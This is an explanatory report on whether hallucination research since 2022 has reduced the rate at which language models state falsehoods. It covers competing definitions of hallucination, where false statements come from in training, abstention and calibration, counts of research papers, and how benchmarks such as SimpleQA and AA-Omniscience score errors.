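# Did hallucination research after 2022 lower the hallucination rates of language models?

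## What is a hallucination, and what would show that research reduced it?

A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models. Their output is nearly always fluent, but some of it is false. When a model presents a false or unsupported statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination. The term comes from psychiatry and remains in use, though some people object to it. In *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)*, Müller, Steiger and colleagues (2026) take seriously the objection that a model doesn't misperceive the truth but produces text without regard to whether it is true.

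Research on hallucination grew quickly after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and later models hallucinate less on many tests, though not on all. This doesn't show that the research caused the improvement, because over the same years developers also built larger models, came under commercial pressure to fix errors, drew on ideas from before 2022 and changed how they score models. Separating these causes requires a clear definition of hallucination and a standard for deciding what caused an improvement.

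### Contradicting a text, contradicting the world

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example of each main kind of hallucination. In one, a news article reports that a company called TechCorp took in $2.1 billion in a quarter, short of the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the model's summary has TechCorp exceeding expectations. A reader needs only the article to catch this error. Summarising is a grounded task, which means the supplied text is supposed to support the output.

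In the other example, a user asks who won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, and the model answers Haruki Murakami, but the winner was Jon Fosse. The conversation contains no document to check the answer against. The model answered closed-book, from what it had learned in training, and its answer contradicts real-world facts.

The same answer can be a hallucination by one standard and correct by the other. Suppose a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, a user asks where Holmes lives, and the model replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. As Liu and colleagues point out, a researcher who studies summarising might mark this as a hallucination, while one who studies general question answering might not. The definition has to read "false or unsupported" because research on summarising also counts a true fact as a hallucination when a summary adds it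 without support from the document.

Many papers call the two kinds "intrinsic" and "extrinsic", but the meanings of these labels have changed. In research on summarising, an extrinsic hallucination is a statement that can't be verified from the source. *HalluLens* (2025), a set of hallucination tests, defines it as a statement inconsistent with the model's training data. An answer that was right when developers gathered the data but is now out of date therefore doesn't count, although it does under the broader definition because the user still receives a falsehood as fact.

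Researchers also differ on whether an error must be confident to count as a hallucination. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that it must, and that a model which outputs "I don't know" has not hallucinated. They audited 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title, from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors they surveyed, 23 agreed that researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, and four reported doing so in their own work. A paper that reports a method "reducing hallucination" may therefore have counted admissions of ignorance as errors.

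Kim and colleagues also sort confident errors by whether rewording the question fixes them. They call an error a semantic illusion if some paraphrase produces the right answer, since the model had the information but the original wording failed to retrieve it. If no paraphrase works, the information is probably missing or inaccessible, and they call the error a confabulation. When they re-tested 14 published methods, those meant to correct errors did far better on semantic illusions. A method can therefore look strong or weak depending on which type of error its test contains.

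### How developers build a model, and where the falsehoods come from

Most leading developers disclose little about their training, but the Allen Institute for AI published the data, code and intermediate versions of its Olmo 3 models, which makes them convenient to study.

Building a language model starts with pretraining. The model is at first a network of adjustable numbers, or parameters, set more or less at random; the larger Olmo 3 model has 32 billion of them. Training software feeds it a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word), and the software adjusts the parameters to make the token that actually came next a little more probable. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports repeating this over as many as 5.9 trillion tokens of web pages, scientific papers and other text. The result, a base model, is good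 at continuing text but is not yet much of an assistant, and it may well continue a question with more questions.

Post-training turns it into one. For Olmo 3 this took three steps:

1. The model trains on examples of good responses, learning to produce text like them.
2. It trains on pairs of responses, one better and one worse, and the training makes the better one more likely relative to the worse.
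3. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own responses, software scores them (by checking a mathematical answer, for instance), and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

One version, Olmo 3 Think, was also trained to write out a chain of thought before its answer, which makes it a reasoning model. Pretraining the 32-billion-parameter model, with two short follow-up stages, took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips, and post-training took about nine days.

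OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) stresses that pretraining doesn't label statements as true or false. The model gets examples of fluent language and has to approximate the overall pattern. This works for spelling, which follows rules, so large models rarely misspell. An obscure person's birthday follows no rule, so a model can't work it out if it appears too rarely in the training data. OpenAI compares this to labelling photographs of pets with each pet's birthday instead of "cat" or "dog". No system, however advanced, could learn to predict those birthdays.

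A model can produce an answer in the right form without having the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday as a day and month, and only if it knew. Three attempts gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All are valid dates, but his birthday is in autumn. The paper develops this intuition into a statistical theory of pretrained models. It also attributes some hallucinations to errors in the training text, some of which models reproduce. Post-training stops models from repeating some of these errors, notably common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

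### Abstention and calibration

A model that lacks an answer can abstain, meaning it declines to answer or outputs "I don't know". In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for and got three different expansions, all wrong. A careful human assistant would have asked for context. Under the grading instructions in *AbstentionBench* (2025), a test of this behaviour, pointing out that a question is faulty also counts as abstention.

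Abstention matters a great deal for reading any fall in hallucination. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, OpenAI compared an older model, o4-mini, with a newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini:

| Share of all questions | o4-mini | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 24% | 22% |
| Answered wrongly | 75% | 26% |
| Abstained | 1% | 52% |

The newer model gave about a third as many wrong answers and slightly fewer right ones, so its errors fell because it answered fewer questions. A model that abstained on every question would never hallucinate, but it would be useless. Other models may improve by learning more facts, and research on abstention would deserve no credit for that.

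To abstain at the right moments, a model needs a usable signal of when it is likely to be wrong. Calibration is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Kalai and colleagues explain it with the example of a weather forecaster. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70% chance of rain, it rains about 70% of the time. A model's confidence can be the probability it assigns to its own answer.

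Base models are fairly well calibrated. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, its leading model of 2023, show good calibration on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and worse calibration after reinforcement learning. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a general pattern, in which training on instructions and human feedback hurts calibration even when accuracy (the share of all questions answered correctly) goes up.

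The most detailed numbers come from Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*. They asked five base models and their post-trained versions 22,267 factual questions, and counted the wrong answers to which a model assigned a probability of at least 95%. The base models gave such answers to 0.2% to 0.5% of all questions, and the post-trained versions to 2.5% to 9.3%. Part of the increase came from the chat format, but in a follow-up on three models, a four- to fourteenfold increase remained when the researchers removed that format. The exact multiples call for some caution, because the paper reports a 35-fold rise for Qwen3-8B in one comparison and a tenfold rise in another, and all five models are small, at 7 to 14 billion parameters. But the rate rose in every pair, which is evidence against the assumption that post-training only ever helps.

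Good calibration alone isn't enough, though. Müller and colleagues note that it is a property of the model's internal probabilities, which the user does not see. A model can state a guess that has a 30% chance of being right in the same tone as a near-certainty.

### Why the problem became urgent after November 2022

Hallucination was a known defect before ChatGPT. Two weeks before ChatGPT came out, Meta released Galactica, a model for scientific writing, with a warning that language models are prone to hallucinate. Meta withdrew it two days later over offensive and inaccurate output. ChatGPT exposed the general public to the same defect, and people began to rely on its answers. In February 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay damages to a customer after the airline's support chatbot invented a refund rule.

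The best-documented trouble from hallucinations is in courts. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a worldwide tally of cases. KIOS's *Penalties stack up as AI spreads through the legal system* (2026) put the tally at more than 1,200 in April 2026 and reported that an Oregon lawyer was ordered to pay $109,700 in sanctions and costs. The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) later put it at 1,600, from 35 countries. These counts can't show whether models got better or worse, because if many more lawyers use chatbots, the number of invented citations can rise even while the share of citations that are invented falls.

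They do show that hallucinations had become expensive for people who relied on chatbots, and so a commercial problem for the companies selling the chatbots. Those companies had a strong reason to work on the problem with or without published research, so commercial pressure is a serious rival explanation for any improvement.

### Five tests for giving research the credit

For research done after 2022 to deserve credit for a fall in hallucination, five things should hold. The cases below are invented.

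1. The research came first. If a company's chatbot stops inventing book titles in March, and the researchers who devise a cure only begin work in June, their cure did not produce the improvement.
2. The method works in controlled experiments, where researchers compare the same model with and without it. If a chatbot with a new fact-checking step answers 20 of 100 questions wrongly, that counts in the step's favour only if the same chatbot without it gets more of the same 100 wrong.
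3. Developers adopted it. If a university team halves a model's wrong answers with a method that makes every reply take ten minutes, and no company uses it, the public's chatbots hallucinate exactly as much as before.
4. The effect is large enough to matter beside other causes. If wrong answers fall from 40% of all questions to 10%, and a larger model accounts for 29 of those 30 percentage points, the method that supplied the remaining one deserves little of the credit.
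5. Without the research, the fall would have been smaller or later. If a company adopts a published trick that its own engineers would have found a month afterwards, the publication gained the public one month.

A method can work and still go unused, as an experiment in the 2026 paper by Kalai and colleagues shows. They had four leading models, from Google, OpenAI, xAI and Anthropic, each give two independent answers to every SimpleQA question. The same model then judged whether its two answers agreed, and abstained if they did not. All four models gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A developer that chooses between versions of a model by accuracy would therefore leave the method out.

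Adoption is also hard to establish because companies often don't disclose what goes into their models. The evidence may be one line in a system card (the report on tests and safety that a developer publishes with a model), or there may be none.

The fifth test concerns the counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the research. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so the evidence has to be indirect. If several groups reached the same idea independently at about the same time, any one of them was easier to replace. It also helps to know whether the idea was in print before 2022, and whether hallucination fell for models whose developers made no special effort to reduce it.

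## How much did research on hallucination grow, and who did it?

By a rough estimate, the main language-technology conferences published nine times as many papers on hallucination in 2024 as in 2022. But research on language models as a whole nearly quadrupled at those conferences over the same two years, so a good part of that growth would have happened even if researchers had not become more interested in hallucination. Several ideas that later work relied on were in print before ChatGPT came out.

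### Counting the papers

The most useful count is by Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLLMs*, a survey of research on the limitations of large language models. They collected about 246,000 papers from January 2022 to March 2025. Most came from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. The other 18,578 came from leading language-technology venues, which the survey labels ACL (Association for Computational Linguistics), although they also include ICLR, a big machine-learning conference.

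The team had too many papers to read, so it narrowed them down in two steps. It first kept papers with at least one of 90 keywords in the title or abstract, which left 64,110. Llama 3.1, an openly available model from Meta, then rated how much each abstract discussed the limitations of language models, from 0 to 5, and the team counted the 14,648 papers rated 3 or higher as "limitation papers". To check the ratings, people rated 445 abstracts themselves. The model's ratings matched theirs about as well as theirs matched one another's (0.74 against 0.75, where 1 is perfect agreement). The team then sorted the limitation papers by topic using two clustering methods, one that put each paper under at most one topic and another that allowed several.

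Papers on the limitations of language models grew more than 12-fold in the ACL group and 28-fold on arXiv, while language-model papers of all kinds grew more than fivefold in the ACL group and nearly eightfold on arXiv. These multiples seem to measure growth in each category's share of all the papers collected. If so, the number of papers in each category grew even faster, because the total collected each year also grew.

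Kostikova and colleagues rank hallucination third overall among the limitations, after reasoning and generalisation (coping with unfamiliar tasks and inputs). But in their 2024 figures, it ranks anywhere from joint second to sixth, depending on the collection and the clustering method.

### How much of the growth belongs to hallucination?

Multiplying the survey's yearly totals for the ACL group by hallucination's share of them gives an estimate of the number of papers:

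| ACL group | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model papers | 1,260 | 2,522 | 4,853 |
| Share on hallucination, several topics allowed | 3.2% | 5.2% | 7.2% |
| Estimated papers | 40 | 131 | 349 |
| Share on hallucination, one topic only | 0.8% | 2.0% | 3.7% |
| Estimated papers | 10 | 50 | 180 |

When papers can be counted under several topics, the growth of language model research alone would have raised the number of hallucination papers to about 155 in 2024, if hallucination's share had stayed at 3.2%. The remaining 194 or so reflect a shift of attention towards hallucination. The shift looks larger when each paper is assigned only one topic, but that count starts at ten papers, too few for the growth multiple to mean much.

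A separate count supports the size of the general boom. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to identify the language-model papers at 77 computer-science conferences. It counted 503 in 2019, 2,027 in 2022 and 7,109 in 2024. The number of papers grew 3.5 times from 2022 to 2024, but it had already quadrupled in the three years before ChatGPT could have had much influence on it.

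On arXiv, the share of language-model papers about hallucination rose from 1.3% in 2022 to 4.1% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT's release. It then changed little, at 4.6% in 2024 and 4.4% in the first three months of 2025, so hallucination research grew at about the same pace as language-model research overall. There were probably around a thousand arXiv papers on hallucination in 2024, but this estimate is rough because the survey gives two different totals for its language-model papers on arXiv.

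Other limitations of language models also drew more research. On arXiv in 2023, the share of papers on hallucination rose by 223%, the share on security risks by 163%, and the share on alignment (getting models to follow human intentions and values) by 102%. Kostikova and colleagues also tested whether hallucination's share of limitation papers rose steadily. Only one of their four combinations of paper collection and clustering method showed a statistically significant rise, from about 10% to 13%. However, their test can miss a single jump followed by a plateau.

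### Why the counts disagree

For 2025 there is a much stricter count. Kim and colleagues, whose audit covered text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title at five major conferences, list all 91 of them. Sorted by year, the list runs as follows:

| | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers with "hallucination" in the title | 1 | 3 | 13 | 28 | 46 |

Growth continued in 2025, at least at these conferences. Neither count includes 2026. The totals for 2024 differ greatly, with 28 papers here and an estimated 349 in the ACL group. The two sets of venues overlap only in part, and Kim and colleagues leave out papers on images, but most of the gap probably comes from requiring the word in the title.

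*AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) gives the clearest example of how much the wording of a search affects the number of papers found. The study searched 14 databases for papers up to October 2023. On Google Scholar, "AI hallucination" returned 17,000 records, and requiring two exact phrases cut this to 89. On PubMed, a database of medical research, one query found 103 papers and a slightly different one found 3. The choice of query can therefore make the growth in research look dramatic or modest.

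A search for the word "hallucination" also returns unrelated work. Maleki and colleagues recount that in 2000, computer-vision researchers used the term for something desirable, adding plausible pixels to sharpen a blurry image. The search also misses work on the same problem under another name. Kostikova and colleagues include "hallucination" in their keyword list, which makes hallucination papers more likely to pass their filter, and they warn that they may undercount work that uses non-standard terms. *Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), a survey of work from 2020 to 2025, uses broader search terms, including "factual inconsistency in generative models" and "reliability of large language models".

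Researchers don't agree on what "hallucination" covers. In 2024, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues audited 103 papers on language technology and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to Müller and colleagues' summary of the study, definitions had drifted, and researchers defined the term differently from how affected users experienced the problem. Kim and colleagues report from the same study that the proportion of papers defining the term has fallen since 2021, and that about 40% of respondents would rather call it "fabrication".

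Any count of hallucination research is therefore a count of papers that use the word, and its meaning changed as the number of papers rose. Of the 17 papers from 2021 to 2023 on Kim and colleagues' list, ten used "hallucination" for output that was unfaithful to a supplied text, such as a summary that departs from the article. Of the 46 papers from 2025, four used it that way and 40 used it for factual errors. The number of papers on unfaithfulness to a supplied text fell from seven in 2023 to four in 2025. Nearly all the growth on the list was in work on factual errors, so growth in "hallucination research" isn't evidence of more work on summarising and similar tasks.

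The term "hallucination" also spread beyond computer science. Maleki and colleagues found almost no definitions of AI hallucination in other fields from before ChatGPT. Less than a year after its release, they had 333 records with a definition, from areas that included medicine and law. Many such papers describe the problem to a new audience, for example by explaining to doctors that chatbots invent references, which is useful but doesn't lower hallucination rates.

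### Who did the work

Xia and colleagues found that companies led language-model research as a whole at first and universities then caught up. Google ranked first or second by number of papers every year from 2019 to 2023, and Microsoft, Meta and Amazon were also near the top early on. By 2024, Tsinghua University, Nanyang Technological University, Zhejiang University and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology were among the leaders. The United States and China held the top two places throughout, and reducing hallucination was a prominent topic in both countries and in the United Kingdom.

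These rankings count papers, but the number of papers is a poor guide to influence on products. Looking at who produced the works that later researchers and developers built on helps show that influence.

Work before ChatGPT included retrieval-augmented generation, which gives a model documents found by search. In 2021, Shuster and colleagues applied retrieval to hallucination in conversation. TruthfulQA tested whether models repeat common misconceptions. WebGPT was a model that could search the web, and InstructGPT was trained on people's judgements of its answers. Self-consistency compares several answers to the same question, and Kadavath and colleagues studied whether models can judge what they know.

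After ChatGPT came more tools aimed squarely at hallucination. Semantic entropy and SelfCheckGPT look for signs of it in a model's own answers. HaluEval, FActScore, SimpleQA and *HalluLens* measure it or the factual accuracy of answers, and *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a theory of its causes. Dates in the table are those of first public release:

| Date | Work | Authors' employers |
|---|---|---|
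| May 2020 | Retrieval-augmented generation | Facebook (now Meta), University College London, New York University |
| April 2021 | Shuster and colleagues | Facebook |
| September 2021 | TruthfulQA | University of Oxford, OpenAI |
| December 2021 | WebGPT | OpenAI |
| March 2022 | InstructGPT paper | OpenAI |
| March 2022 | Self-consistency | Google |
| July 2022 | Kadavath and colleagues | Anthropic |
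| **November 2022** | **ChatGPT released** | **OpenAI** |
| February 2023 | Semantic entropy | University of Oxford |
| March 2023 | SelfCheckGPT | University of Cambridge |
| May 2023 | HaluEval | Renmin University of China, Université de Montréal |
| May 2023 | FActScore | University of Washington, University of Massachusetts Amherst, Allen Institute for AI, Meta |
| October 2024 | SimpleQA | OpenAI |
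| April 2025 | *HalluLens* | Meta, Hong Kong University of Science and Technology |
| September 2025 | *Why Language Models Hallucinate* | OpenAI, Georgia Institute of Technology |

All seven of the earlier works had at least one author at a company, and five had only company authors. University authors are much more common in the later works. A different choice of landmark works would change the exact numbers, but the pattern fits what Xia and colleagues found for the field as a whole.

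OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic build language models and could use their own researchers' ideas without waiting for publication, which also makes credit harder to assign. These companies may pay for a paper because they want a better product, so research and commercial pressure aren't cleanly separate causes.

Not all the early works were aimed at reducing hallucination. Self-consistency was meant to improve answers to reasoning problems, such as arithmetic, and retrieval-augmented generation was mainly meant to help with questions that demand a lot of knowledge. The InstructGPT paper did describe false output as a problem, noting that models can be "untruthful, toxic, or simply not helpful", but Kostikova and colleagues use it as an example of work on alignment and trustworthiness. None of the three has "hallucination" in its title, so a title search like that of Kim and colleagues would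 miss them all.

There was also an established literature under the name "hallucination". In February 2022, nine months before ChatGPT, researchers at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology published *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, which they called the first comprehensive overview of the problem. The survey already covered ways to measure and reduce hallucination in summarising, translation and dialogue, but it called research on reducing hallucination in systems that write out answers to questions "still very preliminary". Answering questions is much closer to what people now use chatbots for, and it is where work after 2022 had the most room to add something new.

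## How do benchmarks measure hallucination?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, with a fixed scoring method, used to compare models. Most claims that models now hallucinate less rest on a handful of benchmarks, which count different things. A "hallucination rate" may be a share of questions, of single claims or of whole summaries. On AA-Omniscience, a prominent test, it is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions that the model did not answer correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has a rate of 86% on this test, although it answered about 37% of all the questions wrongly.

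### Popular misconceptions: TruthfulQA

Some falsehoods are so common in human writing that a model learns them by imitation. *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) tests for these with 817 questions in 38 categories, including health, law and conspiracy theories. One question is what happens if you smash a mirror. The smallest version of GPT-3 answered "You smash a mirror", which is unhelpful but not false. The largest version answered that you will have seven years of bad luck.

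The researchers designed the questions to be hard for GPT-3, OpenAI's leading model at the time. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong, tried them on GPT-3 and threw out the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They used what they learned to write another 380 without trying them on the model.

TruthfulQA counts an answer as truthful if it asserts nothing false. A model that replied "No comment" to all 817 questions would therefore score 100%, so TruthfulQA also scores whether each answer is informative. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of the questions, but answers that were both truthful and informative to only 21%. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87%.

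The researchers marked every answer in the main results themselves. They also trained a version of GPT-3 to mark answers, and it matched the human verdicts 90% to 96% of the time on answers from models it had not seen in training.

TruthfulQA also has a multiple-choice version, with one right answer and four or five wrong ones. Many of the wrong answers paraphrase one another, so the right one can stand out. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (TurnTrout, 2025) showed that a simple decision tree could score 79.6% without seeing the questions. The audit *judging by the cover* found that an answer's opening words can also hint at whether it is true, since 25% of the true answers start with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones.

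TruthfulQA's developers accepted the criticism and released a two-option version. *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* reports that models score much the same on both versions. Models probably weren't exploiting the flaw much, so older results are likely still valid.

### Long answers, one claim at a time: FActScore and LongFact

A biography can contain dozens of claims, so a single verdict on the whole text isn't very informative. FActScore, from 2023, has a model write biographies, splits each one into single claims and checks every claim against Wikipedia. For example, the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867 and won two Nobel Prizes, both in physics" contains four claims: her place of birth, the year, the number of prizes and their field. The last is false because one prize was for chemistry, so the sentence scores 75%.

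FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims, averaged over the biographies that the model wrote

If the model declines to write a biography, the average excludes that request. The basic formula also doesn't penalize short biographies, so one that says only "Marie Curie was a scientist" would score 100%.

LongFact, which Google DeepMind released in 2024, deals with the brevity problem. It has 2,280 prompts on 38 topics, each requesting a detailed answer. Its checker, SAFE, is a language model connected to Google Search. SAFE splits the answer into claims, rewrites each so that it makes sense alone, drops the irrelevant ones, searches for evidence on the rest and decides whether the results support them. The score then combines precision with recall. If S claims are supported and N are not:

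- precision P = S ÷ (S + N)
- recall R = S ÷ K, but never more than 1
- F1@K = 2PR ÷ (P + R)

K is the number of supported claims a reader supposedly wants. With K set at 64, an answer with 48 supported and 12 unsupported claims has a precision of 0.80 and a recall of 0.75, and scores 0.77. An answer with only two claims, both supported, scores 0.06. The choice of K is somewhat arbitrary, and a high K favours long answers.

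OpenAI uses prompts from both tests but checks the answers differently. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its reasoning model o3 lists the factual claims in a response, then another copy of o3 looks them up on the web and marks each one true, false or unsure. A FActScore result from 2023 is therefore not directly comparable to one from OpenAI, because the original test checked claims against Wikipedia and OpenAI checks them against whatever o3 finds online.

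### Short questions with one answer: SimpleQA

In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem of long answers. Their test, SimpleQA, has 4,326 questions with short, fixed answers, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). One person wrote each question and its answer, and a second answered it independently. The team kept the question only if the two answers matched. The question writers also saw four answers from OpenAI models, mostly versions of GPT-4, and could keep the question only if at least one of the four was wrong.

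A language model then grades each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues report two main figures, the share of all questions answered correctly and the share of attempted questions answered correctly. They combine these into an F-score, which simplifies to:

F = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

This formula can reward guessing. One more guess adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, if it is right, 2 to the top. A guess therefore raises the score on average whenever its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. GPT-4o scored 38.4%, so any guess with more than about a 19% chance of being right would have raised its score on average.

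The paper suggests a simple repair, which is to subtract a penalty p for each wrong answer:

score = (correct − p × incorrect) ÷ all questions

A guess now raises the expected score only if its chance of being right is above p ÷ (1 + p). This threshold is 50% when p is 1 and 90% when p is 9.

The choice of formula can change which model scores higher. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and left the rest unanswered. GPT-4o has the higher F-score, 38.4 to 35.0. With a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, Claude scores higher, −7.2 to −22.6 (on a scale from −100 to 100). How much wrong answers matter relative to right ones depends on the use, so neither ranking is correct for every use.

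### Summaries of a supplied text: Vectara's leaderboard

The tests described so far compare a model's output with facts about the world. Since November 2023, Vectara, a company that sells search and question-answering software, has run a leaderboard for a grounded task, in which each model is told to summarise the same documents using only what they contain. A smaller model that Vectara trained for the purpose then checks whether each summary is consistent with its document.

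hallucination rate = inconsistent summaries ÷ summaries that the model produced

Vectara scores each summary as a whole, so a summary with one unsupported detail, even a true one, counts the same as a summary with five. The hallucination rate excludes refusals, so Vectara also publishes the share of documents that each model summarised. A model that copied the first two sentences of every document would have a hallucination rate near zero, although its summaries would be poor.

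### Penalising wrong answers: AA-Omniscience

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, released the AA-Omniscience benchmark in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, filtered and revised them, and people reviewed the results. The tested model has no search tool and is told that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer. Users seldom add such an instruction, so models may guess more in daily use.

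Another model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. With c, p, i and n for the number of responses in each group (p here is not the penalty above), the three main figures are:

- accuracy a = c ÷ (c + p + i + n)
- hallucination rate h = i ÷ (p + i + n)
- index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + n)

The index is the penalty score of Wei and colleagues with the penalty set at 1. The hallucination rate leaves out the correct answers, and people often misread it for that reason. It gives the share of a model's failures that were wrong answers, where the model could have abstained or given a partial answer. To get wrong answers as a share of all questions, call it w, multiply by the share of questions that the model didn't get right:

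w = (1 − a) × h

In April 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 an accuracy of 57% and a hallucination rate of 86% at its highest reasoning setting. The model did not answer the other 43% of the questions correctly, and it gave wrong answers to 86% of those, or about 37% of all questions. The remaining 6% of responses were partial answers or abstentions. The index should then be 57 − 37 = 20, which is the score that *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates* reports.

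GPT-5.5's hallucination rate of 86% means that it rarely declined to answer when it didn't have the correct answer. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had a hallucination rate of 50% and an index of 33, which imply that it answered about 55% of the questions correctly and 22% wrongly. The two models answered nearly the same share of questions correctly, but GPT-5.5 gave many more false answers.

The hallucination rate can also rise when a model gets better. Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly and 30 wrongly, and abstains on 30. Its rate is 30 ÷ 60, or 50%. Its successor gives the same 30 wrong answers but abstains on only 10 questions, because it has learned the answers to the other 20. The successor's rate is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%.

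A model that always abstains has c = 0 and i = 0, so its hallucination rate is 0% and its index is also 0. At launch, an index of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models tested, because only three scored above zero. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge this but note that no real model came close to always abstaining. Even the model that abstained most attempted 42% of the questions. They suggest cutting the penalty for a wrong answer to half a point, which would raise the index of a model that got half the questions right and half wrong from 0 to 25.

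The same silent model would fare very differently on the other tests:

| Measure | Score for a model that always abstains |
|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, share of answers that are true | 100%, the best possible |
| TruthfulQA, share that are true and informative | 0% |
| FActScore | No score, since there are no claims |
| LongFact, F1@K | 0, the worst possible |
| SimpleQA, share of all questions correct | 0%, the worst possible |
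| Vectara, hallucination rate | No rate, since there are no summaries |
| AA-Omniscience, hallucination rate | 0%, the best possible |
| AA-Omniscience, index | 0, the middle of the scale |

Even on a single test, the choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. OpenAI's system card gives SimpleQA results for two of its GPT-5 models. The last two rows below follow from the first two:

| | gpt-5-thinking | gpt-5-thinking-mini |
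|---|---|---|
| Correct, as a share of all questions | 55% | 22% |
| Wrong, as a share of all questions | 40% | 26% |
| Wrong, as a share of attempted questions | 42% | 54% |
| Wrong, as a share of questions not answered correctly | 89% | 33% |

The smaller model gave fewer wrong answers overall, but it was more likely to be wrong when it answered. OpenAI uses "hallucination rate" for the second row, and Artificial Analysis uses it for the fourth.

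### Old questions and leaked answers

Once most models answer nearly every question on a benchmark correctly, it is saturated and can no longer distinguish between them. Wei and colleagues built SimpleQA partly because models had saturated two older sets of trivia questions. To keep new tests useful, developers pick questions that current models get wrong, so the scores don't describe ordinary use. GPT-4o answered 60.8% of SimpleQA's questions incorrectly, but those questions were chosen to be hard for its predecessor. Newer tests are also designed to resemble real conversations more closely. HalluHard, for example, follows each opening question with two more.

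Choosing questions this way also affects comparisons over time. A model gets some questions wrong by chance, and a filter that keeps the questions it missed keeps those too. A different model of the same ability would probably do a little better on the filtered set. Part of any gain over GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, or over GPT-4 on SimpleQA, could therefore come from the filter. Wei and colleagues checked that SimpleQA was also hard for Anthropic's models, so the filter can't account for most of its difficulty.

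Contamination happens when test questions and their answers get into a model's training data, so that the model can score well by repeating memorised answers. TruthfulQA's questions have been public since 2021 and SimpleQA's since 2024. Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the original 6,000 AA-Omniscience questions, and removed those 600 when it revised the test. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* reports that 86 models scored almost the same on the new public questions as on the private ones, with an average gap of 0.2 points. That comparison dates from the launch of the revised test, so it can't rule out later contamination, but it provides a baseline. If future models do much better on the public questions than on the private ones, contamination will be the most likely explanation.

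### Wrong answer keys and unreliable graders

Some of the benchmarks' official answers are wrong. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 SimpleQA questions and examined the 56 answers that the automatic grader rejected. The grader was wrong in 15 cases and the person in 13. The other 28 came from faults in the question or its official answer, such as reputable sources giving different dates for the same event, so SimpleQA's error rate is about 3%. Two outside researchers disagreed with 6% to 7% of the TruthfulQA reference answers they checked, though some of those disagreements were probably the researchers' own mistakes.

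If 3% of a benchmark's questions are faulty, this hardly matters when a model gets 40% of them wrong. But if models get only 5% wrong, more than half of the answers counted as hallucinations could be due to faults in the test.

Automatic graders are a bigger worry for long answers than for short ones. For SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues read 300 graded responses and disagreed with only two of the grades. In real ChatGPT conversations, where claims are messier, OpenAI found that human reviewers agreed with its grader on 75% of claims. When OpenAI's staff looked at the disagreements, they found that the grader had tended to catch more errors than the reviewers. LongFact's grader, SAFE, agreed with paid annotators on 72% of about 16,000 claims. When LongFact's developers examined 100 of the disagreements, they sided with SAFE in 76.

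So 75% agreement doesn't mean that a quarter of the grader's verdicts are wrong. But even random errors make progress look smaller than it is. Suppose a grader catches 80% of false claims and wrongly flags 5% of true ones. If a model's true error rate falls by four fifths, from 10% of claims to 2%, the measured rate will fall by only about half, from 12.5% to 6.5%. A grader that is more lenient towards a newer model's style of writing could instead make progress look larger.

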